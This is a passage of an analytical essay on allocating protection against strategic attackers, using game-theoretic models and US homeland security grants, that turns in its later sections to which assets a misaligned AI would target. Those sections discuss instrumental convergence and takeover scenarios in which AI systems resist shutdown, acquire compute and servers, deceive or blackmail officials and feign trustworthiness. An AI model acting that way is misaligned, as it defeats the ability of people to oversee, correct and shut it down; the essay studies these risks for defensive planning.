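He proposes that officials compare every protective measure with a "null case" in which they spend nothing on the target and use the money saved to rebuild and compensate victims if an attack comes. He allows exceptions where a class of targets is small enough to protect as a whole and losing one would do great harm, such as nuclear plants, major ports and perhaps passenger aircraft. For infrastructure that a country could not do without, he thinks backup systems are usually a better investment than guards because they also help against storms and accidents. Reducing what attackers can gain from a target can also work, as when robbers lost interest in American city buses after passengers had to put the exact fare into a locked box.

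Bier reaches a similar conclusion more formally. Her defender has no fixed budget and weighs the cost of protection against the losses it prevents, without knowing exactly which targets the attacker prefers. If N targets look alike to the defender, each has a 1/N chance of being the one attacked. The benefit of protecting any one of them shrinks as N grows while the cost stays the same, so beyond some number of targets the best policy is to protect none. For example, suppose protection costs 1 and halves the chance that an attack succeeds on a target worth 100. Protecting one target saves 50/N on average, which is less than the cost when there are more than 50 targets. Deflection of the attack to other targets lowers this limit further.

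If one target stands out as more likely to be attacked, Bier's defender behaves, for large N, as though it were the only target. Her example is a capital city's water system in a country with many small ones. But if the attacker is equally likely to hit any target, even a far more valuable one is not worth protecting once N is large enough. She calls it "a hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets" and concludes that protection is worthwhile only when it can be focused on a fairly small number of attractive targets.

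### Measuring how much defence can achieve

Mueller lists many targets of similar value, while the worked examples have a few targets whose values differ sharply. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, propose a measure of this difference called defensibility. It is the extra value that survives an attack because of the defence, as a fraction of the system's total value. Because defensibility has no unit, officials can use it to compare systems whose values are measured differently, such as a water network and a set of military bases.

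They calculate defensibility for a defender who openly and completely protects some sites, against an attacker who then destroys the most valuable site left. One of their data sets lists estimated annual property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas. The total is $719 million, including $413 million in one area and $115 million in the next. Protecting only the top area raises the surviving value from 43% to 84%. Averaged over every number of protected areas from one to ten, defensibility is 53%.

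Another data set, which Bier and Gutfraind invented, has ten sites of similar value, the top three being 719, 712 and 705. Protecting the top site sends the attacker to the next one, which reduces the damage by only 7 out of a total of about 6,300. Average defensibility is 2.5%. Mueller is right in this case, and money for guards would do more good if spent on deterrence or emergency services.

Defensibility can be higher against a calculating attacker than against a random one. In the data set with one dominant area, average defensibility against a single attack is 53% when the attacker seeks the greatest damage and under 9% when the attack strikes at random. The calculating attacker does more harm, but concentrates on places where a defender can prepare. With the ten similar sites, however, defence works somewhat better against random attacks, because the calculating attacker always avoids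 the guarded sites.

The average includes the case in which the defender protects all ten sites, and the calculation assumes that protection never fails and that an attack is certain. Mueller's main complaint is that nearly any given target will almost certainly not be attacked. Protecting a system that scores highly on defensibility can therefore still be a poor use of money if nobody is likely to attack it.

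Defensibility rises with the number of attacks. For the property losses, the average rises from 53% with one attack to 76% with four and 88% with ten. In the five-target example, the guard prevents a loss of 5.3 against one strike and 10 against five. An attacker with one strike responds to a guard by hitting another target, but an attacker that was already going to hit every target has no other target to switch to, so the guard saves the full value of the target he protects. Bier's argument about large numbers of targets also loses its force, because the chance of an attack on each target no longer falls as the number of targets grows.

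Deflection is mainly a problem when attackers are few or their attacks are expensive. When attacks are cheap and numerous, protection is worth buying at any site where it costs less than the loss it prevents, whatever the neighbours do. A guard can cover only one site at a time, so the most helpful measures are those that can be repeated everywhere at little cost. Bier and Gutfraind give the example of desktop computers, whose owners can install an update when someone discovers a new weakness. They contrast these with the growing number of internet-connected devices that were not designed to be easily upgraded. Carlini and colleagues expect cheaper attacks to reach obscure targets, including these devices.

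## When attacker and defender value the targets differently

The trader and the thief value the goods in the warehouses equally, but governments and their attackers often value targets quite differently. Bier quotes Gordon Woo's remark that a strike meant to inspire al-Qaeda's followers needs a target that people in the Middle East would recognise. A famous monument could therefore attract far more attackers than the lives and money at stake there would suggest, while a costly but obscure facility attracts none.

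In the University of Chicago's classroom game *Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019), the attacker and defender value targets differently. The defender divides 100 units among four targets, and each unit placed on a target lowers an attack's chance of success there by one percentage point. The attacker sees the division and strikes one target. In one version, the attacker scores 10 for any success, while the targets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the defender. In the other, every target is worth 2.5 to the defender, but success earns the attacker 4, 8, 12 or 16, depending on the target.

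In the first version, the defender should protect all four targets almost equally, although it values one four times as much as another. If it puts 22 units on the target it values least and 26 on each of the others, the attacker strikes the least valued target, and the defender expects to lose 0.78. In the second version, the defender values all four targets equally, but a good division puts 53, 39 and 8 units on the targets that earn the attacker 16, 12 and 8, and none on the last. The attacker strikes the target with 53 units, and the defender expects to lose about 1.2, compared with 1.9 under an equal split.

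As in the earlier one-strike games, the attacker's values determine how much protection each target needs. The defender's own values determine only which target it would prefer to see attacked when several are equally attractive to the attacker. Real defenders have to guess the attacker's values, which are given in the rules of the classroom game.

### A defender who has to guess

Bier and the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson built a much-cited model of a defender in this position. Its simplest form has two sites. The defender chooses p₁ and p₂, the probabilities that an attack on each site would succeed, each equal to one minus that site's coverage. Lowering these probabilities costs money, the first units of protection help most, and no affordable amount makes a site completely safe. If an attack on site i succeeds, the defender loses dᵢ and the attacker gains aᵢ.

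Both sides know the defender's losses, but only the attacker knows its own gains. The defender has a probability distribution over them. This may treat gains close to the defender's losses as the most likely, but it can't rule out others. The attacker sees p₁ and p₂ and strikes the site with the larger aᵢpᵢ. The defender's expected loss is

d₁p₁ × Pr(a₁p₁ > a₂p₂) + d₂p₂ × Pr(a₂p₂ > a₁p₁)

and the defender either minimises this within a fixed budget or minimises the sum of this loss and the cost of protection.

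The attacker picks the better site, but the defender doesn't know which site that is and can only assign each a probability of attack. These probabilities depend only on the ratio p₁/p₂, so protecting one site lowers its probability of attack and raises the other's by the same amount.

### A site can be too secure

Suppose the defender would lose 10 from a successful attack on either site. The defender thinks the attacker's gain at each site is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the two gains are independent. Attacks on the second site succeed 80% of the time, and the defender can't change that. It can choose any level of protection for the first site for free.

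As long as the first site is at least as well protected as the second, the probability that the attacker picks it is p₁/(2p₂).

| Chance that an attack on site 1 succeeds | Chance that the attacker picks site 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 8.00 |
| 60% | 37.5% | 7.25 |
| 40% | 25% | 7.00 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 7.25 |
| 0% | 0% | 8.00 |

The best level is 40%. Below that, the defender gains less from making the first site safer than it loses as more attacks shift to the second. Perfect protection at the first site is worth nothing, because every attack then goes to the second and succeeds there 80% of the time.

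The effect is stronger if the first site is the less valuable one. If the defender would lose only 5 there, the best plan is to leave both sites equally vulnerable at 80%, for an expected loss of 6. Making the first site completely safe would raise the expected loss to 8, even if the protection were free.

Bier says that any site can become "too secure" in this way, however important it is, and that overspending on unimportant sites wastes money on places attackers were unlikely to choose and makes an attack on a more valuable place more likely. The result assumes that the attacker always attacks somewhere. If attacks are costly enough that good protection sometimes deters the attacker altogether, a very secure site has a benefit that the table leaves out.

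Deflection also gives the defender a reason to publish its plans. A defender who moves first could always choose the plan it would have used in secret, so under the model's assumptions announcing a plan can't hurt the defender and may steer the attacker towards a less damaging target. Bier notes some limits to this argument. An air marshal can't be split between flights, so a government that can't afford one on every flight does better to hide which flights have them. An attacker who wants to hurt the defender as much as possible, but doesn't know what the defender values, could learn it from the pattern of protection. And some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the prestige of breaking in.

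### Unguarded sites that attackers sometimes hit

When both sides value the targets the same way and the attacker has one strike, targets below the cutoff are safe without a guard. If the defender is unsure of the attacker's values, leaving a site unguarded is risky. Bier finds that it can still be the best choice, even if an attack there would certainly succeed. If two sites differ enough in value, attackers are unlikely to want the lesser one, and the same money does more good at the other. Leaving a site unguarded is more often the best choice when the defender's budget is tight.

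*The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) covers both known and unknown attacker values in a single model. A state has two sites, A and B, which it values at 1 and 0.8. Each unit of security costs 0.16, and h units cut the expected damage from an attack to 1/(1 + h) of the site's value. The attacker pays a fixed cost for any attack and may decline to attack. The table gives the state's best plans when it knows the attacker's values for both sites, with A valued at 1.

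| Attacker's value for B | Cost of attacking | Security at A | Security at B | Site attacked | State's loss, including spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0 | A | 0.64 |
| 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.13 | A | 0.68 |
| 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.50 | B | 0.75 |
| 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 1.25 | none | 0.48 |

In the second and third rows, the state makes the two sites almost equally attractive to the attacker, with the site where it loses less for each unit the attacker gains slightly more attractive. In the second row, that ratio is 1 at A and about 1.4 at B, so the state lets the attack fall on A, the site it values more. In the third row, the ratio at B drops just below 1 and the attack moves there. When the attack cost is 0.36, the state does best by preventing any attack, although this requires more than twice as much security as in the third row.

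Mathews and Lowenberg then suppose that the state doesn't know the attacker's values. The attacker's value for A is the larger of two random draws between 0 and 1, and its value for B is that number times a ratio between 0 and some maximum. The state's values stay at 1 and 0.8, and an attack costs 0.20.

| Maximum ratio of B to A | Security at A | Security at B | Chance of attack on A | Chance of attack on B |
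|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 56% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 39% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 22% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 15% | 84% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.96 | 9% | 90% |

As the attacker becomes more likely to prefer B, the state moves protection from A to B. Once the maximum ratio exceeds about 2.8, B gets more security than A, although the state still values A more. In the last row, A has no protection at all, and the attacker still strikes it 9% of the time and destroys its whole value. Even after such an attack, leaving A unguarded would still have been the best plan available. Mathews and Lowenberg could not solve the model in general, so they chose figures that show a wide range of outcomes, and the thresholds don't apply beyond this example.

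Powell also studied a defender who is unsure which targets terrorists prefer, but this defender has a fixed budget and any number of sites. In Mathews and Lowenberg's summary of his argument, moving resources to one site lowers the expected loss there and raises it at the others, partly because attackers shift to them and partly because they have less protection. A government can avoid the second effect if it can also raise its total spending. Bier accordingly finds that extra protection at one site pushes attacks elsewhere more strongly when the budget is fixed.

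### Hedging

Bier criticises earlier models in which the defender's best strategy is to put everything into the few targets that look most attractive. She points out that nobody would spend a whole security budget on defending against smallpox, since attackers might be unable to get the virus or might fear infecting their own communities. A defender who may have misjudged the attacker has a reason to hedge by also protecting targets that look less attractive, in case the attacker prefers them.

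Suppose a defender has one unit of protection for two sites, each worth 10 to it, and h units at a site again cut the chance of a successful attack there to 1/(1 + h). If the defender knows that the attacker values the first site at 8 and the second at 2, it should put the whole unit at the first. The attacker still strikes there, since it expects to gain 4 at the first site and 2 at the second, but it succeeds only half the time, so the defender expects to lose 5.

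Now suppose the attacker's values might be the other way round. If the defender puts the chance of this at 20% or less, the whole unit should stay at the first site. The defender should move about 0.19 of the unit to the second site at 30%, 0.35 at 40%, and half at 50%.

At even odds, hedging lowers the expected loss from 7.5 to 6.7. It helps because of diminishing returns, with the first half-unit at a site achieving more than the second. If both halves achieved the same, splitting the unit would be no better here than putting it all at one site. Finding out the attacker's values in advance would lower the expected loss from 6.7 to 5, a larger gain than hedging brings. This supports Bier's emphasis on intelligence about what attackers want.

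Some models recommend defending every target. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain*, contrasts Bier's model, in which some sites go unguarded, with one by Nikoofal and Zhuang, in which the defender knows only that each of the attacker's values lies between certain limits. That defender uses robust optimisation, which guards against unfavourable values within the limits instead of averaging over them, and defends every target. A defender who can assign probabilities to the attacker's preferences may be willing to leave a site unguarded, but one who knows only the limits has no grounds for calling an attack there unlikely.

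Hausken's own model adds uncertainty about the attacker's resources. In it, the defender's effort first rises and then falls as those resources grow. If a small advantage in effort is usually decisive and the attacker's resources are large, the defender of two equivalent sites may give up on both. So a defender may have reason to leave a site unguarded because it can't win there, however much the attacker wants the site.

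Uncertainty can also lead the defender to protect fewer targets, depending on what the defender is unsure about. In the five-target example, suppose the attacker will hit its favourite target wherever the guard stands, and each target is equally likely to be the favourite. The single guard should then always stand at the target worth 10.

Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, model both kinds of attacker. One kind values the targets as the defender does and responds to the defence. The other attacks its favourite target regardless of the defence, though it adjusts its effort to the defence there. As with strategic and random threats, the defender should spread its budget across targets against the first kind and concentrate it against the second, weighting each target's value by the chance that it is the favourite.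 Using either plan against the wrong attacker causes large losses. They conclude that knowing whether the attacker responds to defences is worth more than knowing which target it prefers, and that the value of both kinds of information disappears as the budget becomes large.

Some evidence suggests that a defender who has to plan without that knowledge should assume a strategic attacker. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) compare plans against an attacker who may be strategic or may strike each target with a fixed probability. They generally prefer the game-theoretic plan even when the attacker is probably not strategic.

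### Estimating what attackers want

A probability distribution over the attacker's values is hard to estimate, because terrorist attacks are rare enough that the historical record gives little help, and intelligence analysts seldom think in numerical values. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) ask experts only to rank some of the targets, then infer the weights on population, expected property loss and other features that would produce such a ranking. They also include an unobserved feature for whatever attracts the attacker that the defender hasn't thought of.

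A test of the method used ten American urban areas and two invented experts. With only population and property loss in the model, the unobserved feature received 31% of the weight for the first expert and 40% for the second. Adding air departures and bridge traffic cut these figures to 24% and 18%. A high weight on the unobserved feature is a sign that the analyst's list of features is missing something important.

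Missing features also distorted the budget. The first expert ranked one area above another, and the higher-ranked area also had the larger expected property loss, $57 million against $36 million. The model with two features still gave it less money, and adding transport reversed the order of funding. Because the experts were invented, the exercise shows that the method can detect a gap in the defender's knowledge, but not that it recovers what any real attacker wants. Real experts would also have little basis for ranking the targets of an attacker with no history, such as a misaligned AI.

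### One defender or many

So far, a single defender has protected every site. If each site has its own defender, each benefits from pushing attacks onto the others. Suppose two sites are worth 10 each, a unit of protection costs 1 and reduces the success of attacks as before, and the attacker's values are as uncertain as in the example of the site that was too secure. The table compares one owner of both sites with two separate owners who each act in their own interest.

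| | One owner | Two owners |
|---|---|---|
| Protection at each site | 1.24 | 2.16 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 45% | 32% |
| Total spending | 2.47 | 4.32 |
| Expected loss from the attack | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Total cost | 6.94 | 7.49 |

The separate owners are safer but worse off. Each owner sees a lower chance of an attack on its own site as a gain, but the attack moves to the neighbour, who then buys more protection too. Because both do this, neither deflects the attack, and both pay for the extra protection. Bier finds that with a very large number of identical sites, the total spending of separate owners can grow without limit, while a single owner of all the sites would spend nothing.

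In her example, an expensive technology makes buildings invulnerable, but only the owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys can afford it. If attackers respond by choosing buildings of 99 storeys, the technology protects those owners but makes the country hardly any safer. This is a reason for the state not to pay for it, unless the attackers want only a few famous buildings and would give up if they couldn't attack them. Insurance may help, because an insurer that covers many buildings still loses money when an attack moves from one of them to another.

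Countries can fall into the same race when terrorists can choose between them. Mathews and Lowenberg report that Cadigan and Schmitt (2010) found the predicted overspending in laboratory experiments. But owners tend to buy too little protection when it also helps others. For example, a computer that resists a virus doesn't pass it on, while its owner pays the whole cost of protecting it. Whether separate owners protect too much or too little therefore depends on whether protection mostly moves attacks to other targets or mostly stops them spreading.

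A national government can also act like a collection of separate owners. Its aviation agency may count only the attacks it prevents on aircraft and ignore any that shift to railways. Bier argues that politics can have a similar effect, because legislators bargain for their own districts.

### Where the American money went

American homeland security grants are her main example. Many states copied the federal guarantee of a minimum share when they passed the money on. Almost a third distributed federal money for emergency services by formulas that considered population but no other measure of need or risk, and California gave each county a base amount of $5,000. An official in a rural county of Washington state said, "We're getting stuff we won't use," and thought the equipment should have gone to Seattle.

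The Urban Areas Security Initiative was supposed to correct this by sending money to the largest and most threatened cities. Within about a year, its list grew from seven cities to 80, including several with fewer than half a million people. With a fixed budget, that would cut the average city's share from 14% to just over 1%.

A defender who is unsure which targets terrorists prefer has a reason to protect more than seven cities. But hedging favours the neglected places that attackers are most likely to prefer, and a flat payment to every county does not single them out. In the two-site example, the second site received nothing until the chance that the attacker preferred it passed 20%. Different figures would change that threshold, but a government would still need some estimate of the attacker's preferences to justify the spending as a hedge.

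The Department of Homeland Security also tried to list what the country had to protect in a National Asset Database, which the department's inspector general criticised in a June 2006 report. Such a list is useful in these models only if it shows how much the loss of each entry would harm the country and how much an attacker would gain from it. Without those figures, the list gives only a count of sites, and a grant formula based on that count would favour whichever state submitted the most entries.

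### Evidence that attacks move

The argument against spreading protection thinly depends partly on deflection, in which attackers respond to protection by switching to other targets or kinds of attack. Research on terrorism offers some evidence that this happens. According to Mathews and Lowenberg, Enders and Sandler found that terrorists turned from hijackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) used time-series methods to study how metal detectors, stronger embassy security and the American strike on Libya in 1986 affected the number of attacks. Brandt and Sandler (2010) found that, as governments defended official and military targets more successfully, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often.

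Counts of attacks are stronger evidence of deflection than shares. Suppose terrorists attack officials 40 times a year and businesses 60 times, and better protection halves the attacks on officials. The share of attacks that fall on businesses rises from 60% to 75% even if no attacks have moved. Deflection would also raise the number of attacks on businesses, and Brandt and Sandler found such a rise. But part of the rise could have another cause, such as new groups that wanted to attack civilians from the start.

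Nikoofal and Gümüs doubt that all terrorists respond to defences. They note that New York, which terrorists attacked on 11 September 2001, and Boston, where hijackings took place that day, were among the leading recipients of homeland security grants between 2000 and 2008. This is weak evidence. Most of that period came after the attacks, so the cities may have received so much money because terrorists had already chosen them.

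Even clear evidence of deflection would not show that protection had failed. Bier suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of success, if the attackers would otherwise have hit something more important. But deflection can also leave the defender worse off, because protecting one target may push terrorists towards methods that kill more people, even if those methods are harder or bring less publicity. Analysts therefore need to compare the harm from attacks, as well as their number, before and after the protection was added.

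### The case for a minimum everywhere

Small-state officials who defended the grant formula didn't usually claim that their states faced the same risk as large ones. Bier cites a journalist who asked them about relative risk and found that they talked about relative worth and their citizens' right to the same protection as other Americans. This is a claim about what a government owes its citizens, and a calculation that minimises total losses can't refute it. Such a calculation may leave people in a small town with no protection even when it values their lives the same as lives in a large city.

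A claim to equal protection could mean equal spending or equal safety. A resident of an unguarded town may face a lower risk than a resident of a heavily guarded city, because attackers are less likely to choose the town. Equal spending would then leave the city resident in greater danger. People who think citizens have a right to equal safety should therefore accept unequal spending, but those who think the state owes every citizen some visible effort should want a minimum level of spending everywhere.

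The political case for giving every state a minimum is that a legislator whose state receives nothing has little reason to vote for the programme. Bier notes that a congressman from Wyoming gains nothing by admitting that his state is an unlikely target. The economist Benjamin Zycher used the term "efficient pork" for payments that buy enough support to pass more urgent measures. If the alternative is no programme, a small minimum for every state can be a minor sacrifice, since the attacker's gain rises only slowly at first as the reserved share grows.

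This argument justifies a minimum only as large as is needed to win the votes. Bier sees reason to doubt that small states needed as much as the 0.75% guaranteed to each state, because the analyst A. Brunet found that most federal grant programmes had a lower minimum.

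## What would make an asset valuable to a misaligned AI

Any estimate of how much a misaligned AI would value an asset has to start from what the AI could do with it, because there is almost no record of attacks by such AIs. For terrorists, analysts can also study past targets.

### To use, to deny or to threaten

An attacker may want to use an asset, deny it to someone else, or threaten its owner with its loss. A burglar who steals a van to drive it wants to use it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant only to deny Iraq the reactor. Ransomware gangs rely on threats, since they have no use for most of the files they lock.

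If the attacker plans to use an asset, its value depends on the attacker's own needs, so the defender has to know how the attacker works to estimate it. If the attacker plans to deny others access to it or make threats, its value depends on how badly other people need it. The attacker will then rank targets much as the defender does, and the defender can estimate their value largely from what it would lose.

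These purposes can conflict, because an AI that destroys an asset can no longer use it or threaten to destroy it. The conflict is sharp for an AI because its computers need electricity. If it blacked out a region to hamper its opponents, it might also shut itself down.

Suppose a power station supplies both an AI and the people trying to stop it. The station's electricity is worth 8 to the AI, and the trouble a blackout would cause those people is worth 5 to it. Destroying the station would leave the AI worse off by 3. A threat to destroy it would also be weak, because anyone who knew these figures would see that the AI would lose by carrying it out. If the AI later gets its own supply, so that the station's electricity is worth only 1 to it, destroying the station brings a gain of 4 and the threat becomes credible. A defender who assessed the station only while the AI depended on it would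 then have the wrong figure, even though the station itself hasn't changed.

An AI may want to control the station even while depending on it. Protection against sabotage may not prevent a takeover that keeps the station running, so the defender may need a separate coverage figure for each.

With data centres, a misaligned AI can be the defender and humans the attackers. The AI would want the data centre it runs on to keep working, while people who discovered the misalignment might want to shut it down. Governments could also want to put each other's data centres out of use. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* raises the possibility that China might consider strikes on American data centres if it were about to lose a race to build superintelligent AI. In that case, the owners and a misaligned AI running there would both want the data centres protected.

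### The argument from instrumental goals

The standard argument that a misaligned AI would want such assets does not require anyone to know its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that the same means are useful for a wide range of goals. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a 2022 talk by Carlsmith, puts the pursuit of power at the centre of the case for worrying that AI could destroy humanity's future.

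Applied to assets, the argument has five steps:

1. The AI has goals and plans ahead to achieve them.
2. Whatever its goals are, it can achieve more if it keeps running, keeps the same goals and has more resources.
3. It will therefore try to secure these things unless its designers prevent it.
4. For a software system, the most useful resources are computing power, the money to pay for it and the infrastructure that keeps it running.
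5. People control these resources and will not hand over as much as the AI wants, so it will take them.

Goldstein offers two reasons to expect AI systems to have goals. Companies want systems that can do valuable work on their own, which requires planning, and training by reward has already produced systems that combine many actions into complex plans. But a system can have goals without having long-term ones. Suppose that taking over a power station uses 5 units of an AI's resources and returns 1 unit a month. An AI whose goals extend over the next ten years gains a great deal, while one whose only goal is a task due in three months loses 2 units. Most infrastructure is therefore worth little to an AI whose goals end with its task.

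One reply is that a group may have longer-term goals than its members. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that forecasters published in 2025, a company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4. Single copies don't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in research, so a developer who tested one for a wish to survive would find none. But the collective seeks to preserve itself and expand, much as human organisations do, because this helps with everything else it wants and because groups that don't do so tend to lose out to others. Another reply, which Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credits to Daniel Dewey, is that even an AI interested only in rewarding itself may keep acquiring energy, space and time to ensure that nobody stops it. This assumes that the AI cares about future rewards as well as present ones.

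### Do all goals favour the same means?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test the second step. He asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random, and finds that it would still have some bias towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires.

The bias against chance appears in a simple choice between getting outcome A for certain, getting outcome B for certain, and tossing a coin between C and D. If each outcome's value to the agent is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. The toss is best less often because its value is the average of two outcomes. The effect is modest, and we can't infer from it whether the agent would try to seize a power station, since that might itself be a gamble.

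Resources matter more when they keep possibilities open. If one choice leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent pick later from three others, an agent with random desires prefers the flexible choice three times in four. Money is a good example of a flexible resource, since its owner can exchange it for many other things. A captured power grid fits less well, because controlling it would open some possibilities and close others, including any that need the cooperation of the people who used to run it.

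Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow's work as a reason to regard the force of these arguments as unsettled. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The claim that resources promote almost any goal requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. The paper argues that neither accounts based on probability nor accounts based on fit support the dangerous kind of convergence.

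Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require this. If an AI that wants to make paperclips abandons that goal, it has not failed to pursue something it wants, because it no longer wants paperclips. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping desires even when they are random, which points the other way. The answer affects what an AI would attack, because an AI that protects its goals has a reason to act against anyone who might retrain it and the equipment they would use. But training could leave a real system with a habit of protecting its goals even if rationality does not require one.

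### How much an AI would risk for more

According to Wikipedia, Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that will be present "unless specifically counteracted", so designers might be able to remove them. Even where a drive remains, it may be weak. Suppose the chess robot wins 99% of its games and would win 99.9% with more computers. If its owner would switch it off for taking them, the robot gains from trying only if the chance of getting caught is below about 0.9%. A robot that wins only half its games would have much more to gain. An AI whose goal has no limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would always have something to gain from more resources, although it too could lose everything if it failed.

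It is also unclear which resources an AI would want. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may not care much about physical resources or territory, and that a conflict with them might be about access to crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists efficiency among the tendencies Omohundro describes. This tendency would lead an AI to adopt better algorithms, so it could do more with the machines it already has. An AI with a limited task might then need no more machines. For an AI without such a limit, better algorithms would make each additional machine more valuable, because the machine could do more work.

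The last step, from wanting resources to taking them, is probably the easiest to doubt. An AI that can earn money can rent computers. If computing time is worth 10 to the AI and costs 3 to rent, stealing it saves only 3, so the target value is 3 rather than 10, and the AI risks discovery. Goods that nobody will sell to an AI, such as freedom from shutdown, would give it a stronger reason to attack. Cappelen and colleagues add that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy its rivals. They compare AI systems to countries, which seek power but don't destroy every rival, partly because countries may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

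Goldstein uses a bargaining model of war to explain why most conflicts don't become violent. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total to each. Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 0.4. War is less attractive to both sides if it would destroy infrastructure they share, so an AI that needs the same power grid as everyone else has a reason to make a deal.

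Such a deal can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances, and Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. It can also fail if one side is growing stronger. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and would have an 80% chance next year, and a war in either year would destroy a fifth of all resources. People who fight now can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources in both years, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI will accept no less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 next year, which leaves them at most 0.36. Even if they keep everything this year, they get only 1.36 in total, so they do better to fight now.

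An AI that foresaw this would have a reason either to disable the means people could use against it or to appear harmless. One of its early targets would therefore be people's ability to turn it off. Goldstein notes that compromise over an off-switch is unusually difficult because whoever wins that dispute has more power in every later one.

### What the scenarios have AI systems go after

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems with roughly human skills might take over. Training such a system would take so much computing power that the same machines could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could earn money and use it to rent more machines, which would run more copies. Computing power and money are the first valuable assets in this scenario because each can be used to get more of the other.

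The AIs are then vulnerable, because people who realised what was happening could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs therefore need property and servers that are safe from shutdown, and they recruit human allies to acquire these, using promises, deception or threats. Military strength comes later, once they have a secure base. Karnofsky's AIs threaten particular people, including political leaders and heads of companies, but threatening to cut off a whole country's power or money is not part of his main account.

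The order is different in AI 2027. The AI doesn't try to leave its developer's data centre, because it expects to be given more responsibility if it appears trustworthy. It uses that trust to design its successor, Agent-5, which then gains influence over company managers and government officials. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in late 2027, but doesn't, because people could probably still "pull the plug". It waits until it has persuaded governments to build a robot-run economy, with factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030 the AI, by then a joint successor to the American and Chinese systems, kills nearly everyone.

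In both scenarios, the AI seeks things it can use long before it destroys anything, because until then it needs people to keep its machines running. The scenarios differ on whether it needs a base outside its developer's control. In Karnofsky's account, the warning signs would be unexplained purchases of property and server time. In AI 2027, the warning sign would be a company or government letting its AI make more and more of its decisions, and no site would come under attack until it was too late.

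People wrote these stories to show that a takeover is possible, so the agreement between them is weak evidence of what an AI would do. Karnofsky calls his details speculative. AI 2027 compares its task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and it includes an ending in which people keep control.

A 2025 RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the harm instead. According to The Sociable, its researchers examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could do considerable damage if it had harmful aims, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the report's first author says an AI would have to aim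 at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without people to maintain it.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers an AI that sets out to kill everyone, so the assets in its analysis are valuable because they could kill people. That makes the report a poor guide to an AI that wants resources, which might have no interest in a weapon that would also destroy its own suppliers. But the report shares an obstacle with AI 2027, where the need to manage without human support delays the attack. The order of events could be different if the AI took control first. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would be in no hurry once people had lost control, and would have billions of years to carry out its plans. On this view, control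 is the asset to protect, because an AI that had it could get weapons and supplies later.

RAND has also run an exercise, the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which an AI already controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants prioritized rapidly analyzing the AI and its cyber activity, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and having a detailed response plan before the crisis. Because the designers decided what the AI would control, the exercise tests how officials might respond and is not evidence of what an AI would choose to take.

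### Control without an attack

In AI 2027, most of the AI's gains come from people who agree to give it what it wants. It does ordinary lobbying and office politics, gives excellent advice, and occasionally blackmails an official when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that the AI can talk anyone into anything. Officials come to depend on the AI, and by mid-2028 they nearly always accept its recommendations.

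An AI that expects people to hand over an asset has little reason to attack it. Suppose control of a data centre is worth 10 to an AI, and it thinks there is a 90% chance that the owners will give it control. Waiting is worth 9, so attacking is better only if it would succeed more than 90% of the time. A defence that stopped one attack in five would deter the AI, but it would not stop the owners from giving it control.

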